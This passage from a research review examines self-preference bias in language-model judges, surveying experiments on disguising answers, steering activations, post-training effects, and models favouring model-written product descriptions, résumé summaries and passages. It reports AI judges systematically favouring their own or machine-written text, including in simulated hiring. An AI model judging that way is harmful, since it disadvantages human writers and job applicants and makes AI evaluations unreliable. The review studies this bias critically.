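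To disguise the judge's answer, another model replaced two of its words with synonyms. Judges then recognised their own answers less often and chose the rival's correct answer more often. In four additional judges, accuracy on these cases rose by 3 to 7 points. The edits seem to have done little damage to the answers. Human raters saw no difference in quality across 2,500 judgments, and the same edits affected a judge's verdict much less when it compared two other models' answers.

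That control does not rule out the familiarity account. Mahbub and Feng borrowed the idea from detectors of AI text, which rely on small edits raising perplexity most for the model that wrote the text. Swapping two words therefore makes an answer less familiar, especially to the model that wrote it, and this could lower its rating even if the judge cannot tell who wrote it.

In some cases, preference also changed when recognition barely did. Mistral Small identified its own answers only 8.3% of the time before the edits and 7.1% after, yet its accuracy rose by 6.7 points, more than that of any other additional judge. In a programming version, restyling the code raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 22.7% to 54.5%, while recognition went from 13.6% to 14.3%. The percentages imply only about 22 cases, so the programming result is at most suggestive.

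Mahbub and Feng tried a more thorough disguise by having each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. Recognition and bias both rose, although both should have fallen if style were the main cue. The researchers attribute this to shared belief, meaning that once the styles match, the judge picks the answer it agrees with and, for the same reason, labels it as its own. Paraphrasing may also have weakened the rival's reasoning, which the human check on synonyms would not reveal.

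To separate the effect of a judge's belief about the answer from the effect of writing style, the researchers swapped the explanations. The judge now saw its own wrong choice defended in the rival's words and the rival's correct choice defended in its own. The three stronger models moved toward the correct choice, so the way an answer was argued could outweigh a model's original choice. The weaker models moved toward the wrong choice. The stronger models may have shifted because they recognised their own text, but familiar wording or the quality of the explanations could explain the shift equally well.

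Some of the errors that the disguise reduced may not have come from self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their stand-in control to three judges on these reading questions, only Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own wrong answers, by 6.5 points.

### Steering a judge away from its own answers

Another approach changes the judge's activations instead of the answers. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct compare its own summaries of 1,000 XSUM articles with GPT-3.5's. A panel of three models from other families supplied the gold judgments.

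They built steering directions in two ways. One subtracted the average activations in biased choices from those in unbiased choices. The other used gradient descent to find a direction that made the judge choose GPT-3.5's summary where the panel preferred it. For comparison, they retrained the judge with DPO. The table shows how often each method reversed the judge's original choice. An ideal method would reverse every unjustified choice of the judge's own summary and leave the other choices unchanged.

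| Method | Unjustified choice of own summary | Justified choice of own summary | Correct choice of GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged direction, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised direction, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Averaged direction, authors labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised direction, authors labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The averaged direction corrected nearly all the unjustified choices, but it also reversed about nine in ten justified ones. It seems to push the judge toward the other summary regardless of which is better. DPO corrected only half of the unjustified choices but reversed far fewer justified ones. A prompt warning the judge about self-preference corrected none of the unjustified choices.

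Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions, or a pattern that no single direction captures. A simpler possibility is that the averaged direction represents the choice itself, since the examples used to compute it differed in which summary the judge was about to pick.

Neither direction came from questions about authorship, so the steering results don't show whether recognition drives preference. A more direct test would use the "self" direction that Ackerman and Panickssery found in the closely related Llama 3 8B. Researchers could add it to the tokens of a summary written by another model and check whether the judge's rating rises. Because that direction also partly represents "good", they would need to compare its effect with that of a direction for "good" that contains no information about authorship.

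## Do models favour their own answers more after post-training than before?

The most direct test of whether post-training causes self-preference is to have a base model and its post-trained version judge the same answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues did this with five pairs of models on 500 AlpacaEval requests. Both models in a pair answered every request, then each chose between the two answers. The DBG scores again measure how far a judge overrates its own answers relative to the gold judges.

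| Model | Base answer wins, gold judges | Base answer wins, base judge | Base answer wins, post-trained judge | DBG before (points) | DBG after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 43.8% | 18.0% | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 33.6% | 9.2% | 17.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.5% | 16.8% | 31.9% | −10.7 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.9% | 17.7% | 16.5% | −4.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 18.5% | 5.7% | 29.7% | −12.8 | −11.2 |

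Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference score fell from 25.6 points before post-training to 0.2 after. If RLHF created self-preference, base models should score near zero and post-trained models should score higher. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that self-preference already exists after pretraining and that post-training does not necessarily make it worse.

Llama 3.1 8B is the extreme case, though. The score fell in two of the five models and rose in three, although the rise for Qwen2.5 72B is too small to distinguish from sampling error. With 500 requests, a score has a standard error of about two points if the judge and the gold judges disagree on a fifth of them. Both Qwen base models heavily underrated their own answers. The Qwen2.5 72B base model chose its post-trained version's answer 94.3% of the time, while the gold judges chose it 81.5% of the time, so a base model can strongly favour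 an assistant's answers without any post-training.

### How much of the 25.6 points could be poor judging?

All of it, in principle. The base model's answers deserved to win only 18.2% of the time, so a coin flip would have scored 31.8 points. Now take an unbiased judge that picks the better answer with probability $c$, whoever wrote it. If its own answers deserve to win a share $a$ of the comparisons, its score is

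$$\text{DBG} = (1-2a)(1-c).$$

With $a = 0.182$, poor judging alone would produce the 25.6-point score if the judge were right about 60% of the time. At 75% accuracy, poor judging would account for 15.9 points, leaving 9.7 for bias. At 90%, it would account for only 6.4. Base Llama's accuracy is unknown because the published win rates don't show how often it agreed with the gold judges on individual requests.

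In another experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues, base Llama 8B compared its answers with those of the 70B base model, before and after DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both sets in an "attractive" style. The 8B model's DBG score, the gap between how often it and the gold judges preferred its answers, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Chen, Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that a shared style reduces self-preference. But the 8B model picked its own answers 49.5% of the time before the rewriting and 49.8% after, which suggests that it was choosing almost at random. The score fell because the gold judges preferred the 8B model's answers more often after the rewriting (42.6%) than before (30.8%). A humorous rewrite gave much the same result, with the 8B model preferring its own answers 48.6% of the time and the gold judges preferring them 41.2% of the time.

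Guessing pulls a judge's choices toward 50%, so an unbiased judge that sometimes guesses should land between 50% and the gold rate. Against the Gemma base model, Llama 8B picked its own answer 60.6% of the time, while the gold judges picked it 45.7% of the time, so guessing cannot explain the whole gap. The Gemma judge also chose Llama's answer more often than the gold judges did, at 51.7%, so part of the gap may come from a preference that base models share. The remaining 8.9-point difference between the Llama and Gemma judges is much smaller than the 25.6 and a better sign of self-preference before post-training.

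The two kinds of judge also received different prompts: base models saw two worked examples of a judgment before each test item, because they do not reliably follow instructions alone, while post-trained models saw none. Chen, Wang and colleagues checked the effect of this difference by giving three post-trained judges the examples too. In six comparisons, the rate at which a judge picked its own answer changed by at most four points (from 82.0% to 78.0% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against its base version). The examples therefore matter little to a model that already knows the task, but a base model has to infer the task from them and might also infer which sort of answer should win. Rerunning the base judges with several different sets of examples would show how much their verdicts depend on the examples chosen.

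An error in the gold judgments would distort the before-and-after comparison twice over. Let $g$ be the gold rate for the base model's answer, and let $w_{\text{base}}$ and $w_{\text{post}}$ be the rates at which the two models choose that answer. Then

$$\text{DBG}_{\text{before}} = w_{\text{base}} - g, \qquad \text{DBG}_{\text{after}} = g - w_{\text{post}}.$$

The gold judges are assistants themselves, so they may underrate base-model answers. If they do so by five points, the first score is five points too high and the second five points too low. For Llama 8B, the error would have to reach 12.7 points to make the two scores equal. In the human check, gold and human verdicts differed by 1.5 to 3 points, but none of the three pairs in that check matched a base model with a post-trained one.

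### Comparing models at the same stage

Chen, Wang and colleagues also paired different companies' models, first as base models and then after post-training. These pairs are more evenly matched, so guessing is less likely to look like bias. They also allow bias to be measured without the gold judges, by taking the rate at which model A picks its own answer and subtracting the rate at which model B picks A's answer. This difference equals the sum of the two models' DBG scores, because $g$ cancels.

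The table shows this gap in points before and after post-training. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. WMT19 is a translation test, used here for German to English.

| Pair | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA | WMT19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B and Qwen 7B | 12.6 → 13.7 | 9.1 → 26.1 | 3.3 → 8.3 |
| Llama 8B and Gemma 9B | 8.9 → 27.0 | 6.1 → 31.2 | 4.4 → 11.7 |
| Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 4.6 → 2.3 | 11.4 → 7.7 | 3.5 → 0.4 |

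The gap grew in all six comparisons of small models and shrank in all three of large ones. Sampling error on a change is roughly six to eight points, so only the three largest increases are clear. Guessing does not easily explain those three, because the gold judges rated the two models' post-trained answers about equal. On TruthfulQA, for example, Llama 8B Instruct picked its own answer over Gemma's 74.4% of the time. Gemma picked Llama's answer 43.2% of the time, and the gold judges picked it 51.8% of the time.

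These figures fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that post-training does not strengthen the bias, at least for small models, but they don't show that it does. On TruthfulQA, base Llama 8B chose its own answers 51.1% and 51.8% of the time, which is what a judge that mostly guesses would do even if it had a preference. Post-training may only have made the model competent enough for an existing preference to show. It also changed the answers being judged, and two companies' assistants may differ in style more than their base models do. Another problem is that on TruthfulQA, a model that has learned a misconception will both write it and judge it to be true.

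### Tuning two models on the same dialogues

To test the effect of training data, Chen, Wang and colleagues tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same dialogue dataset, UltraChat-200k, with the same settings. They compared the tuned models with the base models and with each company's own Instruct model.

| Version | Llama picks own | Gold judges pick Llama | Qwen picks own | Gold judges pick Qwen |
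|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44.4% | 33.9% | 68.2% | 66.1% |
| Tuned on UltraChat | 45.8% | 43.7% | 57.4% | 56.3% |
| Instruct | 54.0% | 47.9% | 59.7% | 52.1% |

Llama's DBG score fell from 10.5 points to 2.1 and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1, while their Instruct versions scored 6.1 and 7.6, respectively. Instruction tuning therefore does not necessarily increase self-preference. (These figures come from the paper's chart; its text at one point attributes the base models' scores to the Instruct models.)

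It is less certain that sharing the data reduced the bias. Llama picked its own answers about as often after tuning as before, and its score fell mainly because the answers improved, which raised the gold rate by 9.8 points. Besides using different data, the Instruct models also had longer training than the UltraChat ones, including preference optimisation. The experiment did not include two models tuned with the same recipe on different sets of dialogues. If such a pair showed the larger bias, the difference in data would be responsible; otherwise, the extra training stages in the Instruct models would be the more likely cause.

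### Style, reasoning and attention

If post-training made models favour a style they had learned, rewriting all the answers in one new style should reduce the bias most in post-trained judges. Rewriting barely changed the bias of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose DBG score against the 70B version was 8.6 points with the original answers, 8.3 in the attractive style and 7.6 in the humorous one. Unlike the base model, it picked its own answers more often when they did better in the gold verdict, and it overrated them by about the same amount each time. The score for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct fell somewhat, from 8.4 points to 5.7 in the attractive style and 5.9 in the humorous one. For Qwen2.5 72B Instruct, the score rose from 2.0 to 5.8 in the attractive style but fell to 1.2 in the humorous one.

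The preference that remains after rewriting could be for content, such as the facts a model selects or the mistakes it makes. Chen, Wang and colleagues checked that the rewriting preserved meaning by comparing numerical representations of the texts before and after. That check would probably miss a corrected error or a tidier argument. The gold judges' preference for the 70B model over the 8B model fell from 68.9% to 57.5% after answers were rewritten in the attractive style, so the rewriting seems to have removed some differences in quality as well as style.

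Three models built on Qwen2.5 32B share the same pretraining but had quite different post-training. Each judged its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The measured bias was 2.6 points for the ordinary Instruct version, 4.8 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned from the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and 0.6 for Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B. The standard error was about two points, so these scores show no clear difference in bias between the three kinds of post-training.

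Two details weaken even that reading. QwQ's answers won 92.4% of the time according to the gold judges, so its score could not have exceeded 7.6 points. Also, one of the three gold judges, DeepSeek-V3, comes from the company whose model was used to train the distilled one. If DeepSeek-V3 overrated the distilled model's answers, the distilled model's score of 4.8 is too low.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also looked for a mechanism in attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. They averaged these weights over the answers by Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version, with each model as the judge. Both judges gave more attention to the Instruct model's answers, which were usually better. Each also gave more attention to its own answers than the other judge gave them, and the researchers suggest that this contributes to self-preference. But the two judges' self-preference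 scores on this pair were 25.6 points and 0.2, so a model can evidently give its own text this extra attention without favouring it much. A stronger test would be to change the weights and check whether the verdict changes.

### Earlier work on human-like biases

The idea that post-training adds biases goes back at least to *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), which tested language models for errors that psychologists had found in people. One is the certainty effect, the tendency to take a smaller sure prize over a risky one that is worth more on average. Another is belief bias, the tendency to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. The researchers posed each problem with and without the element that triggers the error, and scored the change in the model's choices on a scale from −1 to 1.

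OpenAI's original GPT-3 scored 0.00 on the certainty effect. A later version with instruction tuning scored 0.24, and one that also had RLHF scored 0.67. On belief bias with invalid arguments, the same three models scored 0.04, 0.55 and 0.65. Mistral 7B and Google's T5 also became more biased on both tests after instruction tuning. This looks like the pattern a simple account of self-preference would predict, with bias increasing at each stage of post-training.

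However, these measurements have the same weakness as the later ones on self-preference. A model has to understand a problem before it can make a human-like mistake on it. In one test, GPT-3 nearly always chose the last option, whatever the options were, and among the GPT models accuracy on the logic problems rose with bias. The researchers also used the most probable option as the answer for base models but the written reply for tuned ones. When they gave base Mistral unrelated examples to show the format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the instruction-tuned version's 0.29 without examples, so the prompt alone made as much difference as the training.

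These biases also do not concern authorship. A model could learn to prefer guaranteed prizes from the human choices in its training data, but it would not learn from those choices to prefer its own essays.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), a follow-up by the same lead author, reached a different conclusion about the source of the biases. The researchers tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, each separately on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds per combination. Across 32 biases, models that shared a base model resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data. On a clustering measure whose maximum is 1, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both values are low, so neither factor separated the models clearly. Some of OLMo's biases reversed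 direction after tuning instead of growing.

This design would work well for studying self-preference because it has the arms that the UltraChat experiment lacks, and repeating the tuning shows how much of a result is due to chance. Some biases in the follow-up were near zero with one seed and much larger with another. Chen, Wang and colleagues had only one released checkpoint per model and stage, so a before-and-after difference such as Llama 8B's could partly reflect this kind of chance variation.

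### Judges at successive checkpoints

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant shows only the combined effect of all the post-training stages. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr (which starts from Mistral 7B), through the individual stages. Every checkpoint wrote very short stories, then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. The researchers tested whether a judge was more likely to choose a story the more predictable it was, with length held constant.

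They first tested whether each judge could do the task by asking it to choose between a story and the same words in random order. When asked which was better, every checkpoint picked the real story at least 88% of the time. When asked which was more creative, both base models still passed, but all five post-trained checkpoints failed, and Zephyr picked the scrambled words 87% of the time after instruction tuning. A base model can therefore be the better judge, and changing one word in the question can change which checkpoints appear competent.

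The models' stories became more predictable after post-training, as expected. Average surprise per token, measured by the other family's base model, fell by 7.0% to 9.2% for OLMo 2's stories and by 24% to 25% for Zephyr's. The judges' preference for predictable stories barely changed. For each nat of difference in average surprise per token, the OLMo 2 base model was 5.7 percentage points more likely to choose the more predictable story as better. The figure was 4.8 after instruction tuning, 6.4 after DPO and 6.9 at the end of post-training. Zephyr slightly favoured the less predictable story at every stage. The data are consistent with an increase of up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in predictability, so they rule out a large change but not a small one.

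These results suggest that if tuning strengthens self-preference through familiarity, it does so more by making a model's own text familiar to it than by raising $\gamma$, the weight of familiarity in its judgements. During post-training, OLMo 2's writing became about 0.69 nats per token more familiar to the family's final model, after allowing for the familiarity that all chat models share. If judges respond to that familiarity as the OLMo 2 base model responded to predictability, the bias would grow by about 4 points ($0.69 \times 5.7$) even if $\gamma$ stayed the same. For Zephyr, the same calculation predicts no increase.

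Post-training changed other preferences more than it changed self-preference. When asked which story was better, the OLMo 2 judges favoured shorter stories more strongly after post-training, while the Zephyr judges favoured longer ones more strongly. If a before-and-after comparison doesn't account for length, such a change could look like a change in self-preference.

Each pair in the study compared a story from one training stage with a story from another, so the study could not distinguish a preference for predictable writing from a preference for writing from a particular stage. The researchers tried to remove this confound by creating pairs from a single checkpoint that differed only in predictability, but too many of the less predictable stories were incoherent.

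The study tests one possible cause of self-preference but does not measure self-preference itself, because no judge read stories written by models from its own family. Work on other biases shows that it is feasible to measure a bias after each stage of post-training. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), the overall rate of bias in OLMo 3 7B roughly doubled with instruction tuning, to 35.8%, then rose to 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after RLVR.

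The OLMo 3 32B checkpoints would be the natural choice for measuring self-preference in the same way, because *From Simulation to Enaction* already shows at which stages they begin to process their own text differently. Each checkpoint would judge the same set of answers, written by all the checkpoints and by unrelated models. The stand-in answers of Roytburg and colleagues would control for poor judging.

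## Do models favour their own text or model-written text in general?

A judge that picks its own text over a person's may favour its own writing, or it may favour anything a language model wrote. Separating the two requires several models to both write and judge, so that each text is judged by the model that wrote it and by others. In such experiments, the preference for model-written text is large and common across models, while any extra preference for the judge's own text is much smaller and often undetectable.

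### Five writers and five choosers

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each wrote a competing description of every item. The same five models then compared each of these with the human-written description, in both orders, and chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. They were not asked to judge the writing itself.

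The models did not always have the same information as the human writers. For products, GPT-4 reduced the human description to a list of features, and the models wrote from that list. For papers, they received everything except the abstract. For films, they received only the title and year, so their summaries could differ from the human ones in content as well as style.

Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of text, faced the same choices without knowing who had written each text. Of the model-written texts, they saw only those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the model-written description.

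| Items | GPT-4's text, people | GPT-4's text, models | GPT-3.5's text, people | GPT-3.5's text, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues count as bias only the amount by which models' rate of choosing model-written text exceeds people's. By that measure, the bias is 53 percentage points for GPT-4's product descriptions and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

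Some of the gap may come from how the researchers counted undecided people. In the study's earlier version, *AI AI Bias* (2024), they kept people's "no preference" answers in the total but dropped the models' unusable answers. Without the "no preference" answers, the share of people's answers favouring GPT-3.5's text rises from 46% to 53% for abstracts, but only from 29% to 34% for product descriptions, so the product result is more secure.

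Position bias has the opposite effect, because a habit of picking the first text pulls every rate toward 50% when each pair is shown in both orders. A model that takes the first text regardless of who wrote it in 80% of trials, and picks the model-written one in 90% of the rest, would choose model-written text only 58% of the time. Llama picked the first product in 73% of trials, so its rates may understate its real preference.

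### Is a preference for style a bias?

Yu (2025) questioned this interpretation in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter to the journal that published the study. The descriptions had no authorship labels, so the models may have responded to regularities of style rather than to authorship. The human texts may also have been less polished. And if developers train models to communicate effectively, a preference for text that does so could reflect efficiency rather than prejudice.

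Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues answer in *Reply to Yu et al.* (2025) that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that scientists put a lot of effort into abstracts. They accept that the models may be reacting to style, through a halo effect in which AI-like prose makes the item look better. They still consider this a mistake, because prose style is poor evidence about a product, and people who write without a model are disadvantaged either way. On efficiency, they argue that text that persuades models more than people is effective only when the readers are models.

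The reply is convincing about who gets harmed, but the experiment can't show that the choices were mistakes. Each pair of descriptions covered the same item, and the model had to pick one, so it had little basis for choosing except the writing. A clearer test would pair a model's description of a slightly worse product with a person's description of a better one. If models chose the worse product more often than people did, the writing style would be distorting their decisions.

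The human baseline is also weak, because only six human assistants judged each kind of text and they can't represent shoppers or scientists. Kulveit and colleagues agree that the baseline needs larger and more varied groups.

### The own-model premium

The experiment also contains the data needed to look for self-preference. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the study's public records, which hold 21,828 valid choices. For each kind of item, they form a table of five writers by five choosers. Let $y_{ij}$ be the share of trials in which chooser $j$ picked writer $i$'s text over the human one:

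$$y_{ij} = \mu + u_i + v_j + \lambda\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average share, $u_i$ is how much writer $i$'s text appeals to all choosers, $v_j$ is how much chooser $j$ leans toward model-written text in general, and $e_{ij}$ is the residual. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so $\lambda$ is the extra share a model gives its own text.

The estimate of $\lambda$ is the average of the five own-text cells minus the average of the other twenty. The effects $u$ and $v$ cancel because each model appears once as writer and once as chooser among the own-text cells, and four times in each role among the rest. For products, the estimate is 0.788 minus 0.775, or 0.013.

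To test whether chance could produce such a difference, Żatuchin reassigned the choosers' names in all 120 possible ways. The $p$ value is the proportion of these assignments in which the premium was at least as large as the one observed.

| Items | Own-model premium | $p$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | +0.013 | 0.24 | −0.026 to 0.053 |
| Papers | −0.010 | 0.74 | −0.046 to 0.027 |
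| Films | +0.054 | 0.07 | −0.013 to 0.121 |
| All three | +0.019 | 0.14 | −0.008 to 0.046 |

In 4 of 15 cases, the model that chose a writer's text most often was the writer's own model, compared with the 3 expected by chance. With all three tables combined, the analysis had an 80% chance of detecting a premium of 3.4 percentage points and a 97% chance of detecting one of 5 points, but it could easily have missed one of 2 points.

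The models' shared preference for model-written text is far larger than their preference for their own. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people, so even the lowest model rate was 41 points above the human rate. The pooled estimate of the extra preference for a model's own text is only 0.049 in log-odds, the scale of the bias term $b$. A judge with that much bias would choose its own text over equally good text from another model 51% of the time.

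The film results come closest to showing a premium, but they are also the least stable. Across three runs of the same test, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time, while its unusable answers rose from 22 to 142. The pooled premium looks highly significant in an analysis that treats every trial as independent. However, the variance between cells is about four times what sampling alone would produce, so that analysis overstates the significance.

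Position bias can make a model look biased for or against its own text. Llama chose its own product descriptions 63% of the time, about 20 points less often than it chose other models' descriptions. But the order of the texts decided 72% of its choices about its own descriptions, compared with 26% of its choices about other models' descriptions. When it chose the same text in both orders, it picked its own 83% of the time, 2 points more often than it picked other models' text.

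The premium is also an average over five models, so one model's bias toward its own text could cancel another's bias against its own. Yang and colleagues found both kinds of bias among 20 newer judges. The analysis therefore rules out a sizeable premium common to these five models, all from 2024 or earlier, but individual models may still favour their own text. The analysis also includes only one pair of models from the same company, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They chose each other's text slightly less often than the statistical model predicts, but one pair is too little evidence to settle whether models favour text from their own family.

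Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the answer matters to that business. The underlying counts are public, so others can check the calculation.

### When a model's own text repeats its beliefs

A similar table from an earlier experiment does show a premium for a model's own text. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave models a factual question with two passages of about 100 words each. One came from Wikipedia, and a model had written the other as background for the question. In the set of questions used here, the Wikipedia passage led to the right answer and the model-written passage led to a wrong one. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 each served as both writer and reader.

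The models' answers mostly matched the generated passage, which was wrong. When the generated passages were its own, GPT-4 answered only 17.7% of these questions correctly. The bias score is the share of answers that matched the generated passage minus the share that matched the retrieved one, divided by the sum of the two shares. It runs from −1 to 1, and a model that answered every one of these questions correctly would score −1.

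Żatuchin applies the same method to these scores and finds an own-model premium of +0.148. The $p$ value is 0.042, the lowest possible with the 24 reassignments of four models. This scale is twice as wide as a scale of shares, so the premium corresponds to about 7 percentage points.

One explanation is that a model writing from memory puts its own beliefs into the passage. When it later trusts that passage, it may be agreeing with the facts, regardless of how the passage is written. But in the product experiment, the models wrote from a supplied list of features, so their beliefs mattered much less.

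Tan and colleagues had already tested for this by removing questions where the reader's answer without any passage matched either passage. On the remaining questions, the average score was 0.575 for a reader's own passages, 0.542 for passages by the other model in its family, and 0.434 for passages by the other family. A reader's own passages therefore had an advantage of about 0.104 over all the others combined, down from 0.148 before the questions were removed, so agreement with the reader's initial answer accounts for roughly 30% of the original advantage.

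Beliefs could still explain some of the remainder. A model that writes a wrong answer into a passage presumably finds that answer plausible, even if it answers differently when asked directly, and its sibling may find it plausible too. Most of the remainder is shared within the model family, since a model's own passages score only 0.03 above a sibling's. The comparison between pairings of writer and reader is only approximate, because each pairing had its own set of questions.

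The general preference for generated passages has two other likely causes. The generated passages repeated more of the question's wording, and they were complete short texts, whereas the retrieved passages often broke off mid-sentence. When the researchers cut off longer generated passages in the same way, GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.75 to 0.48 and Llama 2 13B's from 0.61 to 0.22. A model can therefore favour model-written text partly because of how the experimenters prepared the human text.

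### Résumés

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied hiring, where either preference could keep people from getting jobs. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. Nine models each read a résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary. Each model then saw only its own summary and the human one, in random order, and chose between them.

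The researchers measured bias as the difference between how often a model chose each kind of text. To control for quality, they used a statistical model that adjusted for features such as length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The five largest models still had biases of 67 to 82 points. GPT-4o's bias was 82 points, which means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time. Mistral-7B's bias was 28 points and Llama 3.2 3B's was 12.

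These controls capture quality only in part. Two summaries can have similar length and tone even if only one mentions the applicant's best achievement. The human summaries also ranged from 3 to 1,216 words, while the researchers told the models to write between 32 and 84 words, the range covering the middle half of the human summaries by length. In a second check, 18 people each compared 30 pairs of summaries. The three models in this check consistently chose their own summaries even when people preferred the human one, which is harder to explain by quality.

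The bias also appeared in a more realistic test, in which the models revised the human summary instead of writing a new one, but it was generally weaker.

But the judge wrote every model-written summary in these comparisons, so the 82 points combine both preferences. Separating them requires the comparisons between models, which used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The table converts the differences Xu and colleagues report, before quality controls, into the rate at which each judge chose the first model's summary.

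| Summaries compared | First model as judge | Second model as judge | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | 64.0% | 69.5% | −5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 | 84.5% | 53.4% | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | 72.5% | 49.2% | 23.3 |

GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's summaries over its own, and it chose them more often than DeepSeek did. The results for the other two pairs look like self-preference, but Llama split its choices almost evenly in both. If Llama was mostly guessing, or choosing by the order of the texts, the two models in each pair could differ in their choices without either favouring its own summaries.

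After the quality controls, DeepSeek's bias toward its own summaries was 15.5 points when compared with Llama's and 12 when compared with GPT-4o's, but 72 when compared with human text. GPT-4o still favoured DeepSeek's summaries over its own, and Llama showed little preference. Measured against human judgments, none of the three models showed significant self-preference. But that check was too small to rule out much. The 95% interval for Llama against GPT-4o, for example, ran from −22 to 47 points.

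In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants whose summaries were written by the model judging them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries. Xu and colleagues describe this as an advantage of using the same model as the employer. But their comparisons between models suggest that a different model could often help just as much, and an applicant being screened by GPT-4o might do better with DeepSeek.

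The remedies do not show that self-recognition causes the bias either. Telling the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced Llama's bias from 79 to 30 points, but GPT-4o's only from 82 to 61. Taking a majority vote between GPT-4o and two small Llama models cut the bias to 30. Replacing the small models with coin flips would have cut it to about 41, so much of the improvement could come from adding noise.

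### Do people like the same text?

Models might share a preference for model-written text because it is good, in which case human readers should prefer it too. Whether they do depends on the reader. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had writers from leading US creative writing programmes and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Readers then compared the excerpts without knowing who had written each one.

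The 516 college-educated general readers picked the AI excerpt as better written 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model, but they barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 28 trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), which appears to report on the same experiment, puts the experts' preference for human writing at 82.7%. General readers tended to praise writing that flowed and was easy to follow, while the experts looked at narrative voice, characters' inner lives, and the use of imagery and syntax.

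Other studies show a similar split. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists two earlier comparisons in which average readers favoured the model's text and two in which literary experts favoured professional writers. Factors other than expertise also matter. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers preferred human translations of books, even though several noticed none of the usual signs of AI writing.

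Models thus resemble general readers more than experts, but they favour model-written text much more strongly. On abstracts and film summaries, the research assistants and the models mostly favoured the same kind of text, so a preference shared with people could explain a good part of the models' choices. On product descriptions, people mostly chose the human text while models overwhelmingly chose the model-written one, so a shared preference can't explain the models' choices there.

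Fine-tuning can separate quality from assistant style. After Chakrabarty and colleagues tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the predicted share of readers choosing its excerpts for quality rose to 58% among experts and 70% among general readers. The AI detector Pangram flagged only 3% of these excerpts, compared with 97% of the earlier AI excerpts. Model judges should prefer the tuned excerpts if they respond to the qualities that people like, and the earlier ones if they respond to assistant style. Neither paper reports which excerpts model judges prefer.

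### Where could a shared taste come from?

Similar post-training is a natural explanation. If raters at different companies reward the same features, the toy case of RLHF predicts the result of the product experiment, in which all assistants favoured the same text and none favoured its own. Reward models from outside OpenAI also scored GPT-4's stories above human ones. Newer systems seem to share preferences too. Żatuchin cites work by Wu and colleagues in which Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of the rules describing which web pages AI search engines favour.

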